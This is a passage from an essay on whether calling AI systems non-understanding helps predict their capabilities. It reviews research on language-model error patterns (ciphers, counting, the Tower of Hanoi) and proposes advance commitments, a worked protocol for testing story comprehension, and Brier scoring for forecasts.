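On the no-difference view, understanding has no effect on behaviour. One reading of Searle's Chinese Room suggests this. If every message could get a good reply without understanding, no task would reveal the lack of understanding. But Searle wasn't committed to this view, because he only supposed for the sake of argument that the replies were good. He could still have doubted that any real program would produce them.

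The no-difference view is compatible with any performance, good or bad. On this view, a system without understanding is exactly as likely to succeed as one with it, so the likelihood ratio of a failure is 1, and a chatbot's botched answer is no evidence that it doesn't understand. Skeptics often cite such failures as evidence, but anyone who holds this view has to ignore them along with the tests that machines pass.

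On the error-pattern view, a system without understanding makes different mistakes from one that has it. It might do well on familiar questions and badly on the same questions in an unusual form. This rules out a system that lacks understanding but makes the same mistakes as one that has it. The view still allows for improvement, because a pattern can persist while the mistakes become rare.

On the ceiling view, there is some task that a system without understanding will never do, however large it is and however long it runs. This is the easiest view to refute if its holder names the task. Gary Marcus makes a milder version of the claim when he forecasts that AI will not do certain things by a given date.

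The philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of "competence without comprehension" gives a general reason to doubt the ceiling view. In his 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, he compared a termite mound with the Sagrada Família, Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona. The two look alike, but only Gaudí had a plan. Natural selection has also produced eyes and wings without understanding anything. Dennett thought that comprehension comes in degrees and is built out of competences, and he did not conclude, as the no-difference view does, that it makes no difference.

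Something that does a task well without understanding it can still make predictable mistakes. A reed warbler raises its own chicks well, but it will also keep feeding a cuckoo chick several times its size. Someone who knows that the bird responds to begging can predict this mistake, but cannot infer from that how good reed warblers could become at raising their own chicks.

### When the word adds something

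The three views disagree about one comparison. Let K be everything already known about a system's abilities, S its success on a new task, and U the claim that it understands the subject. The word "understanding" has predictive content for that task only if

P(S | K, U) ≠ P(S | K, not U).

A lack of understanding predicts something about capability only if the chance of success still differs with and without understanding after the forecaster has taken the system's record into account. On the no-difference view, the two chances are equal for every task. On the error-pattern view, they differ for some class of tasks that the skeptic can describe. On the ceiling view, the chance of success without understanding is close to zero for at least one task, and stays there however good the rest of the record becomes.

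Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that a system understands contract law. If systems with the same record pass a new kind of question 80 percent of the time whether or not they understand contract law, her forecast is 80 percent and the argument about understanding doesn't affect it. If they pass 90 percent of the time with understanding and 50 percent without it, her forecast is 70 percent, and it should fall to 50 percent if she learns that the system lacks understanding.

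The comparison is useful only if someone can judge whether a system understands without seeing how it does on the new task. If a skeptic waits for the system to fail and then concludes that it never understood, the judgment is based on the failure, so the two will always match.

The case of Clever Hans shows how the word "understanding" can help predict capability. Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin who tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof, and the interview in Quanta Magazine treats such a horse as a cautionary tale. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was watching his questioners, who unintentionally tensed and relaxed as he reached the right number. A schoolchild who answered the same sums correctly would have an identical record, but anyone who knows how Hans does it can predict that he, unlike the child, will fail when the questioner doesn't know the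 answer.

Someone who has only seen the show learns something from being told that Hans does not understand arithmetic. They learn much more from being told that he stops tapping when the questioner relaxes, because they can then predict which sums he will get wrong. Once they know that, the claim about understanding adds nothing to their forecast. The same is true of LOOK-UP and EQUATION, the two programs that predicted how far objects fall. The word "understanding" is a rough substitute for facts about mechanism, and it is useful mainly to people who don't have those facts.

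Researchers can sometimes find the conditions under which a language model's apparent ability fails, as Pfungst did with Hans. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), Dai and Fan asked models how many times a symbol appeared in a list that contained nothing else. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, counted short lists correctly and made its first error at 27 items. On longer lists it repeatedly gave certain numbers, such as 60 and 100. A test using only the short lists would not have distinguished the model from a one-line counting program.

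Inside the network, Dai and Fan found a quantity that rose in a straight line with the true count until the point where the answers went wrong. When they copied in internal numbers from a run with a different count, the model's answer changed, so the network was using this quantity. Beyond the breaking point, the model often no longer favoured the correct number even when they forced it to begin its answer in the right format, so it had lost the count and not merely misreported it. However, they examined the answers and the internal quantity over the same lengths, so they have shown that the two break down together, but not that the breaking point could be predicted from short lists.

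### Predicting errors from the training goal

The most successful prediction of this kind started from what language models had developed to do, not from a lack of understanding. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) argues that they developed mainly to predict the next word of Internet text. Biologists reason about animals the same way. Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds a year and have to find them again, so biologists would expect them to have better spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend much less on stored seeds. Experiments confirm this.

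McCoy and colleagues derived three predictions from the training goal:

1. Models will do worse on rare tasks than on common ones that are no more complex.
2. Models will do worse when the correct answer is an improbable piece of text, even if the task has only one correct answer and probability ought to be irrelevant.
3. Improbable questions will also hurt, but less than improbable answers.

The argument for the second prediction uses Bayes' rule. The most probable output for a given input is the one that maximizes

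P(input | output) × P(output).

When a cipher has an exact rule, the first factor is 1 for the correct decoding and 0 for everything else, so the second factor makes no difference. But a trained network's estimates are seldom exact. Suppose its first factor is 0.95 for the correct decoding and 0.05 for a near miss that is 100 times as common a phrase. The products are then 0.95 to 5, and the correct answer gets only 16 percent of the probability. If the correct phrase is instead 100 times as common as the near miss, it gets more than 99.9 percent. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a network should behave as if it did this calculation, not that it actually does.

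They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven simple tasks, including decoding rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. To vary how probable the answers were, they took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They replaced some words to make less probable sentences, such as "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?", and then shuffled the words to make them less probable still.

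| GPT-4's task | What varied | Higher-probability version | Lower-probability version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | Probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse the order of some words | Probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | How common the variant of Pig Latin is | 42% | 23% |
| Encode in rot-13 | Probability of the question | 21% | 11% |

People often use rot-13 online to hide spoilers, but shift-12 ciphers are rare. When McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 a shift-12 message that meant "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", it replied "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The reply is fluent English but almost entirely wrong, as the theory would predict.

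*Embers of Autoregression* claims that some tasks are harder for language models than others, and expressly does not claim that models are incapable of the harder ones. It therefore supports predictions about patterns of error, but not about a limit on capability. Its claim is easy to confuse with a much weaker argument, that a system trained only to predict words cannot be doing anything sophisticated inside. Keller and Eisenmann reject that argument because simple goals can give rise to complicated ones. Evolution, for example, rewards little more than survival and reproduction, yet animals defend territory and form social bonds. McCoy and colleagues can accept this, because they use the training goal only to predict where errors will fall.

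The predictions for the next test had been in print for a year, so readers did not have to trust that they came first, as they must when one paper reports both a prediction and its test. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it had trained to reason through problems before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave it some of the same tasks. On the cipher, o1 scored 92 percent when the answer was most probable and 47 percent when it was least probable, compared with 51 and 13 percent for GPT-4. Both scores rose steeply, but the gap between them did not close.

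Task rarity had a much weaker effect on o1, and at first seemed to have none. The effect reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by having o1 sort words that all began with the letter i into reverse alphabetical order. On acronyms, o1 scored 100 percent on the common version, which uses the first letter of each word, and 99.9 percent on the rare version, which uses the second. But it used far more hidden reasoning tokens on the rare version.

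A skeptic who said only that GPT-4 did not understand ciphers would have expected mistakes, but would not have expected them to depend on how ordinary the answer was. McCoy and colleagues predicted this, and an enthusiast who thought GPT-4 partly understood ciphers could have predicted it too by thinking about how OpenAI had trained it.

### The same errors without the word

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, tried to explain a model's mistakes with a few measurable quantities. They had GPT-4 decode seven-letter strings encoded with alphabet shifts of 1 to 25. Some decoded to common words such as "mariner", and others to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". GPT-4 scored zero at most shifts when it had to answer at once, but averaged 32 percent when it wrote out its working letter by letter, which researchers call chain-of-thought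 prompting.

They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each of several quantities changes the odds of a correct answer. These included the probability of the correct answer as text, the frequency of the shift on the Internet, and the minimum number of steps needed to decode each letter. One can decode a shift of n by counting back n places or forward 26 − n, so the minimum is min(n, 26 − n), which is 1 for a shift of 25 and 13 for a shift of 13. All three quantities had clear effects, and the regression reproduced the main rises and falls in GPT-4's accuracy. The probability of the encoded question was also included but had no significant effect.

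Accuracy jumped at a shift of 13, presumably because rot-13 is by far the most common shift online. Task length alone would predict the lowest accuracy there, since a shift of 13 needs more steps than any other. The probability of the answer also had an effect. If GPT-4's working spelled S, T, A, Z, for example, it might give the final answer as STAY. It got at least one letter wrong in its working but the final answer right in 55 of 100 rot-13 examples where the answer was a common word, compared with 19 where it was an improbable string.

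Compute, the third rival explanation, also matters, but GPT-4 benefited from extra tokens only when it used them to write out the letters. When Prabhakar and colleagues told it to think about each letter silently and print an asterisk instead, its accuracy fell back to roughly what it had been without any written steps.

If a forecaster has the three quantities for a particular cipher, it is hard to see what "GPT-4 does not understand ciphers" would add to her forecast. The claim might even mislead her, because GPT-4 was almost perfect when Prabhakar and colleagues posed the same puzzle with numbers in place of letters. Anyone who had concluded from its results on the letter version that it lacked the underlying rule would have predicted failure on the numbers.

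Skeptics could reasonably answer that a system understands a cipher to the extent that its accuracy does not depend on how common the shift is or how probable the words are. A program that simply applied the rule would be equally accurate in every case. This definition allows for degrees of understanding, which can be measured with a regression. But people would often fall short of this standard too, since most of us would find it easier to reverse a sensible sentence than a scrambled one.

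Ciphers are also unusually easy to analyse. Nobody can say how often something like a given contract dispute appeared in a large model's training data, so "it doesn't really understand contracts" may be the best available substitute for "it has probably seen few contracts like this one". The second warning is still better when someone can give it, because a lawyer can use it to decide which contracts to check.

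### The dispute over the Illusion of Thinking

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, six Apple researchers (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) offered evidence for something closer to a ceiling. They tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of N disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 and 10 disks need 1,023. A program checked every move.

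On small puzzles, ordinary models did about as well as the reasoning models or better. On medium ones, the reasoning models were ahead, and beyond a certain size both scored zero. As they neared that size, the reasoning models began to reason less, although they had plenty of their token budget left. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

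Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. The puzzles require actors and their agents to cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom, and six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues had marked the models wrong for failing to solve these impossible cases.

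Lawsen also argued that models failed the Tower of Hanoi because the answers were so long. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks at most. Even within the limit, a model that gets each token right 99.9 percent of the time has less than a 0.005 percent chance of writing a perfect 10,000-token answer. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always succeeded, though there were too few trials for firm statistics.

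Shojaee and colleagues accepted part of this and dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They replied that the Hanoi collapse came well before that, at seven or eight disks, as Lawsen also acknowledged. Lawsen explained this by saying that models choose to stop because they think the answer is getting too long, and one model had written as much. But Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks, which need 255 moves, the first wrong move came at around move 40. Stopping to save space would not explain a wrong move partway through the list.

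A constant error rate per move does not fit the results either. If half of all attempts went wrong by move 40 at a constant rate, only about 58 percent of attempts at the 31-move puzzle would be correct, but Claude got nearly all of them right. Claude also made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but fewer than 50 with 12. Something about the larger puzzles made each move harder, so answer length does not fully explain the failures.

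The failure hardest to blame on output limits is in River Crossing with only three pairs, where the solution takes 11 moves and Claude went wrong after about four. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of this puzzle are probably rare on the web, so few appeared in the models' training data. They add that a problem's difficulty for a language model depends more on what the model learned from its data than on how much computation the problem needs. McCoy and colleagues had predicted this same frequency effect, which explains the failure without claiming that the models cannot really think.

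One of Shojaee and colleagues' own experiments also counts against blaming the failures on a lack of understanding. When they put the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the model had only to follow it, performance did not improve. Critics suspected that the models already knew this famous method, so the researchers repeated the test with a less familiar puzzle and got the same result. If the models had failed because they did not see how to solve the puzzles, the method should have helped. Their difficulty seems to have been in following a long procedure exactly, which the person in the Chinese Room does perfectly.

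This makes it odd that Shojaee and colleagues use the Chinese Room to defend not letting models write code. They say the room illustrates that one can use tools effectively without real comprehension. But it illustrates even better that one can carry out a written procedure without comprehension, so doing that perfectly would not have shown that a model understood. Lawsen's test has models write a program for the Tower of Hanoi instead, but this is a standard exercise that they have almost certainly seen, so success is only slight evidence that they grasp the puzzle.

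Keller and Eisenmann read the Apple paper as concluding that reasoning models do not think, and object that this treats thinking as all or nothing, when people also think to different degrees. The title suggests that reading, but the paper's stated conclusion is narrower, that the models fail to reason in a general way beyond certain levels of complexity. Those levels differed between models, so they measure the limits of particular models and do not show that there is a limit for all of them. GPT-6 Astra's success at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is also hard to reconcile with a barrier to general reasoning just above the models of early 2025.

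### Error patterns in newer models

The idea that models struggle with long, exact procedures has held up better than the idea of a barrier. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (October 2026) asked models to work out what real programs would do. A program is a complete set of instructions, so the task resembles the Apple experiment that supplied the method. Some questions asked for the final output, and others for the program's state at a checkpoint, in two versions.

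| Model and setting | Final output, short | Final output, long | State at a checkpoint (two versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5%, 63.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning off | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8%, 12.6% |
| DeepSeek V4, high reasoning | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8%, 39.8% |
| DeepSeek V4, reasoning off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2%, 0.5% |

Reasoning doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the short outputs and raised its scores on program state by more than 50 points, so compute predicts a great deal about the scores here. Longer programs still lower the score at the highest setting, but 77 percent is far from a collapse to zero. Even longer programs might produce one.

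Unfamiliar forms also still cause trouble. *A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation* (2026) reports a test of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, on small programs written in a standard form and in an alternative form that goes against usual expectations. GPT-5 used more tokens on the alternative form, much as McCoy and colleagues had found that o1 spent extra effort on rare versions of tasks. Even with a larger token allowance, GPT-5 remained less accurate on the alternative form than on the standard one.

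Dai and Fan tested more than 100 model variants and found that all had limits on counting. Newer models often counted further, but all lost count far short of the amount of text their developers say they can handle. Reasoning versions used several times as many tokens as their ordinary counterparts for little or no gain, so extra compute hardly helped here, although it had helped greatly with the programs. Changing the repeated symbol or the punctuation between symbols moved the limit for several models, even though neither change affects the correct count. GPT-5.4 mini also miscounted more when it had to solve a reasoning or coding problem at the same time.

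Dai and Fan conclude that the models have no general counting rule and only a finite stock of internal states, like a child counting on fingers. Their finding about punctuation supports this, since a general rule would work whatever separates the items. The limit on how high the models can count is weaker evidence. Most people would lose their place in a list of several hundred identical letters, and might then guess a round number like 500, as the models did. We wouldn't say that such a person didn't understand counting. A comparison with people under the same conditions, without pencil marks or a finger on the page, would show which of the models' errors are unusual.

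Models make these errors when working without tools. McCoy and colleagues suggested in 2024 that developers might overcome the effects of probability by adding non-probabilistic components, such as a module that runs Python code. A model that can write and run one line of code will correctly count a list of any practical length. Shojaee and colleagues reply that tools make AI systems more useful without improving their reasoning. They may be right, but an accountant who wants to know how many entries are in a ledger mainly needs to know whether the harness lets the model count them with code.

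## How to write a commitment that can be checked

After the results were in, the Apple researchers and Lawsen argued about how long an answer could be and whether a model could answer with a program. They could have settled both points before anyone ran a model. An advance commitment is a public statement, made before the result is known, of what outcome would count against one's view. It is useful only if people on both sides would later agree about whether that outcome had happened.

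Many published claims fall short of this standard. In 2022 Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis listed things an AI would have to do to count as generally intelligent. One, as worded in Marcus (2022), was to "read novels and reliably answer questions about plot, character, conflicts, motivations". Marcus also forecast that AI would not manage this in 2029. *By 2029, will any AI be able to read a novel* is a prediction-market question based on that forecast. Its creator had to appoint a judge (himself, not Marcus) and decide whether "in 2029" meant the start or the end of the year, and he still had no figure for "reliably".

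A commitment that leaves less to argue about has nine parts:

1. The system and its harness. Huili Chen and colleagues separate claims about a whole class of systems, such as language models, from claims about one trained model, a trained model with tools or human instructions, and a team of models and people. Unless the commitment says which it means, a skeptic can put a success down to the search tool, and an enthusiast can put a failure down to the lack of one.
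2. The ability. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report test results as if the score and the ability were the same thing. If the two sides haven't agreed on how they are connected, the loser can say that the test measured something else.
3. New or sealed test items. Otherwise the model may have seen the answers. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, reports that GPT-4o and DeepSeek's models did sharply worse on programming problems dated after their release or the end of their training data.
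4. A threshold set against measured human performance. Without one, a skeptic can compare the model with an ideal reader and an enthusiast can compare it with a bored one.
5. A cost limit. Without it, an enthusiast could win with a system that engineers built by hand for this one test. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027*, a bet between Marcus and a former OpenAI policy researcher, suggest about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task.
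6. A date. Someone who says "soon" can otherwise wait forever.
7. Named judges. If nobody has chosen them, each side will judge the result for itself.
8. A probability. "Might" and "probably won't" are compatible with either result.
9. What each side will concede. Without this, a skeptic can accept that the model passed and add that passing never mattered, and an enthusiast can accept that it failed and say the next one will pass.

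### Committing before the model exists

Scientists often preregister a study, which means publishing a dated record of their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before they collect data. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist for AI tests, covers whether developers registered what a test would measure, and how they would choose or exclude tasks, before they built it.

Registering a prediction is worth much less if the model has already been released. A skeptic can try a hundred prompts in private, find one that makes the model fail, and then register a prediction that it will fail. An enthusiast can do the same with successes. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers register the whole procedure, along with rules for which future models count, and then run it on the first qualifying model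 released afterwards. The rules have to be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether a new release qualifies, for example by setting a price per token or a minimum score on some benchmark.

Researchers tested the idea of committing to a prompt and settings before the model to be tested is released. They used two tasks where they already knew the truth. In one, a model had to say whether AI had written peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. They ran 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models and noted which ones produced a false finding. In about 73 percent of those cases, the same combination did not produce the false finding on the next model released. They also registered their own experiment in March 2026. Seven combinations had produced false findings on the previous model, and only one of them did so on the first eligible model released afterwards.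 These tasks involved classifying documents, so the figures may differ for tests of ability, but the same rule would stop either side from trying prompts until one gave the result it wanted.

Another way to keep the answers out of the training data is to invent the subject. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, registered criteria for testing models on invented physics, such as a world in which force equals mass times velocity. The models read everyday descriptions of each world, worked out its laws, predicted new cases and reviewed their own work. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 6 of 15 runs in total in that world, and none of 15 in a more complicated one called Decay World. In Decay World they almost always got the direction of a change right, but often got its size wrong by reverting to ordinary physics.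 This is more informative than "models do not understand physics" because it identifies which answers to distrust.

### A protocol for stories

Suppose a skeptic says that models do not understand stories, and an optimist disagrees and asks what she expects to see. She predicts that models will do well on questions about what happened in a novel and badly on questions about what the characters want, believe and hide. They could sign the following commitment.

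| Part | What both sides agree to |
|---|---|
| System and harness | The best model on public sale on 1 October 2027, chosen by its scores on four practice novels. It gets the full text and can reread it and take notes, but has no web access or human help |
| Ability | Answering questions about a novel in at most 60 words each |
| Items | 20 unpublished novels of 70,000 to 120,000 words, with 30 questions on each |
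| Threshold | An average no more than 3 percentage points below that of human readers, and no more than 10 points below them on any type of question |
| Cost | $200 of computing per novel, the same as a reader's fee |
| Date | Tests in October 2027, result by 31 December 2027 |
| Judges | Three named people, one chosen by each side and the third by those two |
| Probability of a pass | Skeptic 10 percent, optimist 80 percent |

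The novels have to be unpublished because published ones attract reviews and study guides. A commenter on the prediction market thought someone could pass by feeding a chatbot every study guide and term paper on the Internet. *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories* (2025) deals with the problem by summarizing books and changing the names of characters and places, but a model could probably still recognize a famous plot.

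For each novel, two people write eight questions about what happened and in what order, eight about why characters acted as they did, and six about what a character wrongly believes at some point ("Who does the uncle think wrote the letter?"). They also write four about things the narrator hides or gets wrong, and four about what would have happened if some event had gone differently. The novelist checks the sample answers. The question writers must finish before anyone runs a model on the book, and they cannot drop a question because a current model gets it right.

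The human baseline comes from 200 people who read at least six novels a year, with ten assigned to each book. They read on a locked tablet so that they can't consult a chatbot. Like the model, they can look back at the text while answering. Their average determines the pass mark, so nobody knows the exact figure in advance. If the readers average 78 percent, the model needs 75.

Someone then mixes the model's 600 answers with the readers' 6,000 and removes anything that shows who wrote them. Two graders who know the book mark each answer right or wrong, and a third decides when they disagree. At a minute per answer, the first two graders spend a total of 220 hours. Models could grade more cheaply, but Zhang found that model judges that were reliable in one invented world were not necessarily reliable in another, so people would have to check them on these novels first. The graders also guess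 whether each answer came from a person or a machine. If they usually guess right, an editor rewrites all the answers in one plain style and new graders mark them.

The two sides also write their concessions in advance. If the model passes, the skeptic will say publicly that models can follow a novel about as well as regular readers, and will stop citing a lack of understanding as a reason to doubt it. She can still believe that models understand nothing. If the model fails, the optimist will say that models cannot yet do this, and he won't blame the harness, because he approved it.

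The 3-point margin is somewhat arbitrary, but that matters little if both sides accept it beforehand. In *Students' motives for restricting academic freedom*, a study that opposing researchers designed together, one side registered 20 percent support for restrictions as the level it would call a problem. It described that figure in much the same way.

### Severe tests and remaining loopholes

The protocol needs so many questions to count as what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a severe test. A claim passes such a test only if the test would probably have shown the claim to be false had it been false.

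Suppose the human average is 78 percent and the model would get 72 percent of such questions right in the long run. It would reach the overall pass mark of 75 percent by luck about 6 percent of the time with 600 questions, but 37 percent of the time with one novel and 30 questions. A model as good as the readers would reach the mark on 600 questions about 97 percent of the time, so the test is also fair to people who expect the model to pass. These figures treat the questions as independent. A model that misread one novel would miss many of the questions about it, so luck matters somewhat more than in these calculations.

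The protocol still has weaknesses. New novels resemble old ones, and a model that has read thousands of detective stories may guess the murderer without following the plot. The judges can check for this by giving the model the questions without the novel. If it does well, the questions can be answered without reading the book. The question writers may also write unfair or careless questions. The twenty novelists who agree to share their manuscripts may be unusual, and their books may be simpler than most. Finally, the best model on 1 October might fail and one released a week later might pass, so the skeptic could win the bet without learning much about what later models can do.

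### Scoring the forecasts

The skeptic's 10 percent and the optimist's 80 percent allow readers to score them. The usual method is the Brier score,

(p − o)²,

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens.

| Forecast of a pass | Score if the model passes | Score if it fails |
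|---|---|---|
| Skeptic, 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Optimist, 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |

The skeptic can't improve her expected score (lower is better) by exaggerating. If she thinks the chance is 10 percent and says so, she expects to score 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. If she says zero to sound firmer, she expects 0.10, because she sees a 10 percent chance of scoring 1.

One result does not show who is the better forecaster. A pass is 8 times as probable on the optimist's figure as on the skeptic's, and a failure is 4.5 times as probable on hers as on his, so either result would be some evidence, but it could easily be luck. Suppose they make ten such forecasts with the same probabilities, and models pass three of the tests. The optimist's average score is 0.46. The skeptic's is 0.25, which is much better than his but the same as that of someone who said 50 percent every time. She was right about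 seven of the ten tests but was overconfident, which a list of wins and losses would not have shown.

The same rule applies to forecasts by enthusiasts. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review, includes a forecast by Aidan McLau, who gave a probability of 0.6 that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. None did, so he scored 0.36. His forecast was wrong, but it was a good commitment because nobody has to argue about what he meant.

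### What working with an opponent can settle

The skeptic and the optimist wrote their protocol together, which psychologists call an adversarial collaboration. A well-known recent example tested two theories of consciousness. Lucia Melloni and other scientists, in a group called Cogitate, began planning it in 2018 (Zimmer, 2025, The New York Times). They published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) and reported the results two years later.

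According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front, plays a central part. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and the network responsible is probably at the back of the brain. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) tested three predictions of each theory, using pass and fail criteria that supporters of both had agreed to. Neutral teams recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each, and then analysed the data.

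Each theory failed a test that its supporters had called important. The workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when a picture appeared and another when it vanished, but none of 655 electrodes there showed that pattern. Integrated information theory predicted lasting synchrony between areas at the back of the brain, but the researchers did not find it.

By Mayo's standard, the workspace theory's failure is more informative. The same analysis detected the double burst in ten electrodes elsewhere in the brain, so it would probably have detected one in the prefrontal cortex if there had been one. The missing synchrony is weaker evidence against integrated information theory, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas where the researchers had to look for it, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The theory's supporters blamed the small number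 of electrodes and suggested that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than they had predicted. They could be right, but they did not choose those frequencies beforehand.

Ferrante and colleagues gave no verdict on the theories and invited readers to weigh the evidence. They had pointed out that theorists could change their claims about which part of the brain matters while keeping the mathematical or computational core, much as Lakatos would have expected. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, supporters of the workspace theory have since published their own interpretation of the data. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes planned tests of the same two theories in monkeys and mice.

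The collaboration settled whether certain predictions came true, but not whether either theory was correct. Likewise, a skeptic who makes a good commitment about AI may see her predictions refuted and still keep her core claim.

A researcher will probably keep her view even if the test goes against her. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 researchers from 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34 percent reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no change, and 41 percent gave answers too complicated to classify. None said the results favoured their opponent's view over their own, and Isch and colleagues knew of no collaboration in which one side had openly admitted complete defeat. All 29 came from projects that had been published or nearly had been, so the sample is likely to be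 fairly agreeable.

Nautilus reports that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who advised Cogitate, thought these projects could be worthwhile even if the adversaries never changed their minds, because other people might. This is a good reason to put the concessions in writing. If the skeptic refuses to concede after the model passes, readers can see what she had agreed to say.

A collaboration can also produce weak predictions. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which describes another test of theories of consciousness, explains that a theory that implies little about an experiment may need extra assumptions to predict anything, and its supporters then have little confidence in the prediction. The stated probability lets readers see this. A skeptic whose objection is really about experience might put the chance of a pass at 50 percent, and readers would know that the story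 test has nothing to do with her view.

Cost is less of a problem for AI than for consciousness research. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* points out that projects like Cogitate take years and millions of dollars, and that there are more than two dozen theories to compare. The readers' fees in the story protocol come to $40,000, and researchers can rerun the test on every new model until the novels leak.

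### Where commitments stop helping

Once the protocol is public, a developer can commission or generate a thousand novels and train a model on similar questions. A narrow commitment encourages this, as ARC-AGI may have done. To guard against it, the judges could choose a second task after the model goes on sale, such as following a stage play or a family's letters. A model that has learned to follow stories should manage the new task, but one that has only practised questions about novels might not.

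A broad commitment is harder to train for but takes more judgement to check. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions* marks this "false in the relevant sense", because the reviewer thought counting lines of code was not a relevant measure. Amodei might well disagree, and the wording of his prediction does not settle who is right.

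Some people avoid vague words by using economic statistics. Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, quotes a wager offered by the writer Freddie deBoer, a skeptic, that the economy will stay basically "normal" through February 2029. DeBoer chose measures such as unemployment and GDP because terms like AGI let people "move the goalposts endlessly". The wager is easy to check but is a poor test of understanding, since an economy can stay normal if firms are slow to adopt even a very capable machine.

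Someone who makes only a constitutive claim may be unable to sign such a commitment. For example, no score on the novels would count against Cheryl Chen's view about being embedded in the world, so nobody can use it to forecast what models will be unable to do. A skeptic who also wants to make that forecast has to commit to the auxiliary assumption behind it.

Optimists should have to fill in the same nine parts. Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, comes close with a forecast on whether AI will be able to judge violations of chess's touch-move rule, which requires a player who touches a piece to move it. The system has to be about as reliable as a careful person who knows the rules, miss fewer than 1 percent of blatant violations, and usually give reasonable justifications in ambiguous cases. Khoja puts the probability at 40 percent. Enthusiasts who say that models already understand stories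 should be willing to sign the optimist's half of the protocol, including what they must say in public if the model fails.

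## Predictions and bets on the record, and how they came out

The forecasts that skeptics and optimists have published are looser than the story protocol, but several are old enough to check. Gary Marcus made or provoked most of those.

### What Marcus said about GPT-2

Marcus set out his case in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020. He praised the model's fluency and its ability to stay on a topic and cope with typing errors. But he wrote that it had "no idea what it is talking about", and argued that its answers were highly unreliable because it lacked a clear sense of what concepts mean.

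When he typed that he had grown up in Athens and left GPT-2 to fill in the language he spoke fluently, it gave "Greek", and it was also right for Rome, Rio de Janeiro and Shanghai. He then tried five places that had presumably appeared less often in its training data. It gave Spanish for Figueres, which is in Spain, but Creole for Mykonos, English for Hamburg, and Spanish for both Cleveland and Trenton. He also typed that Delphi is in Greece and had GPT-2 complete a sentence about the language a man from there most likely speaks. In three tries it gave Greek, Latin and Coptic Arabic. When he wrote that everyone in Springfield loves Susan and that Peter lives in Springfield, one of its continuations was that Peter "didn't even know that Susan was a ghost until tonight".

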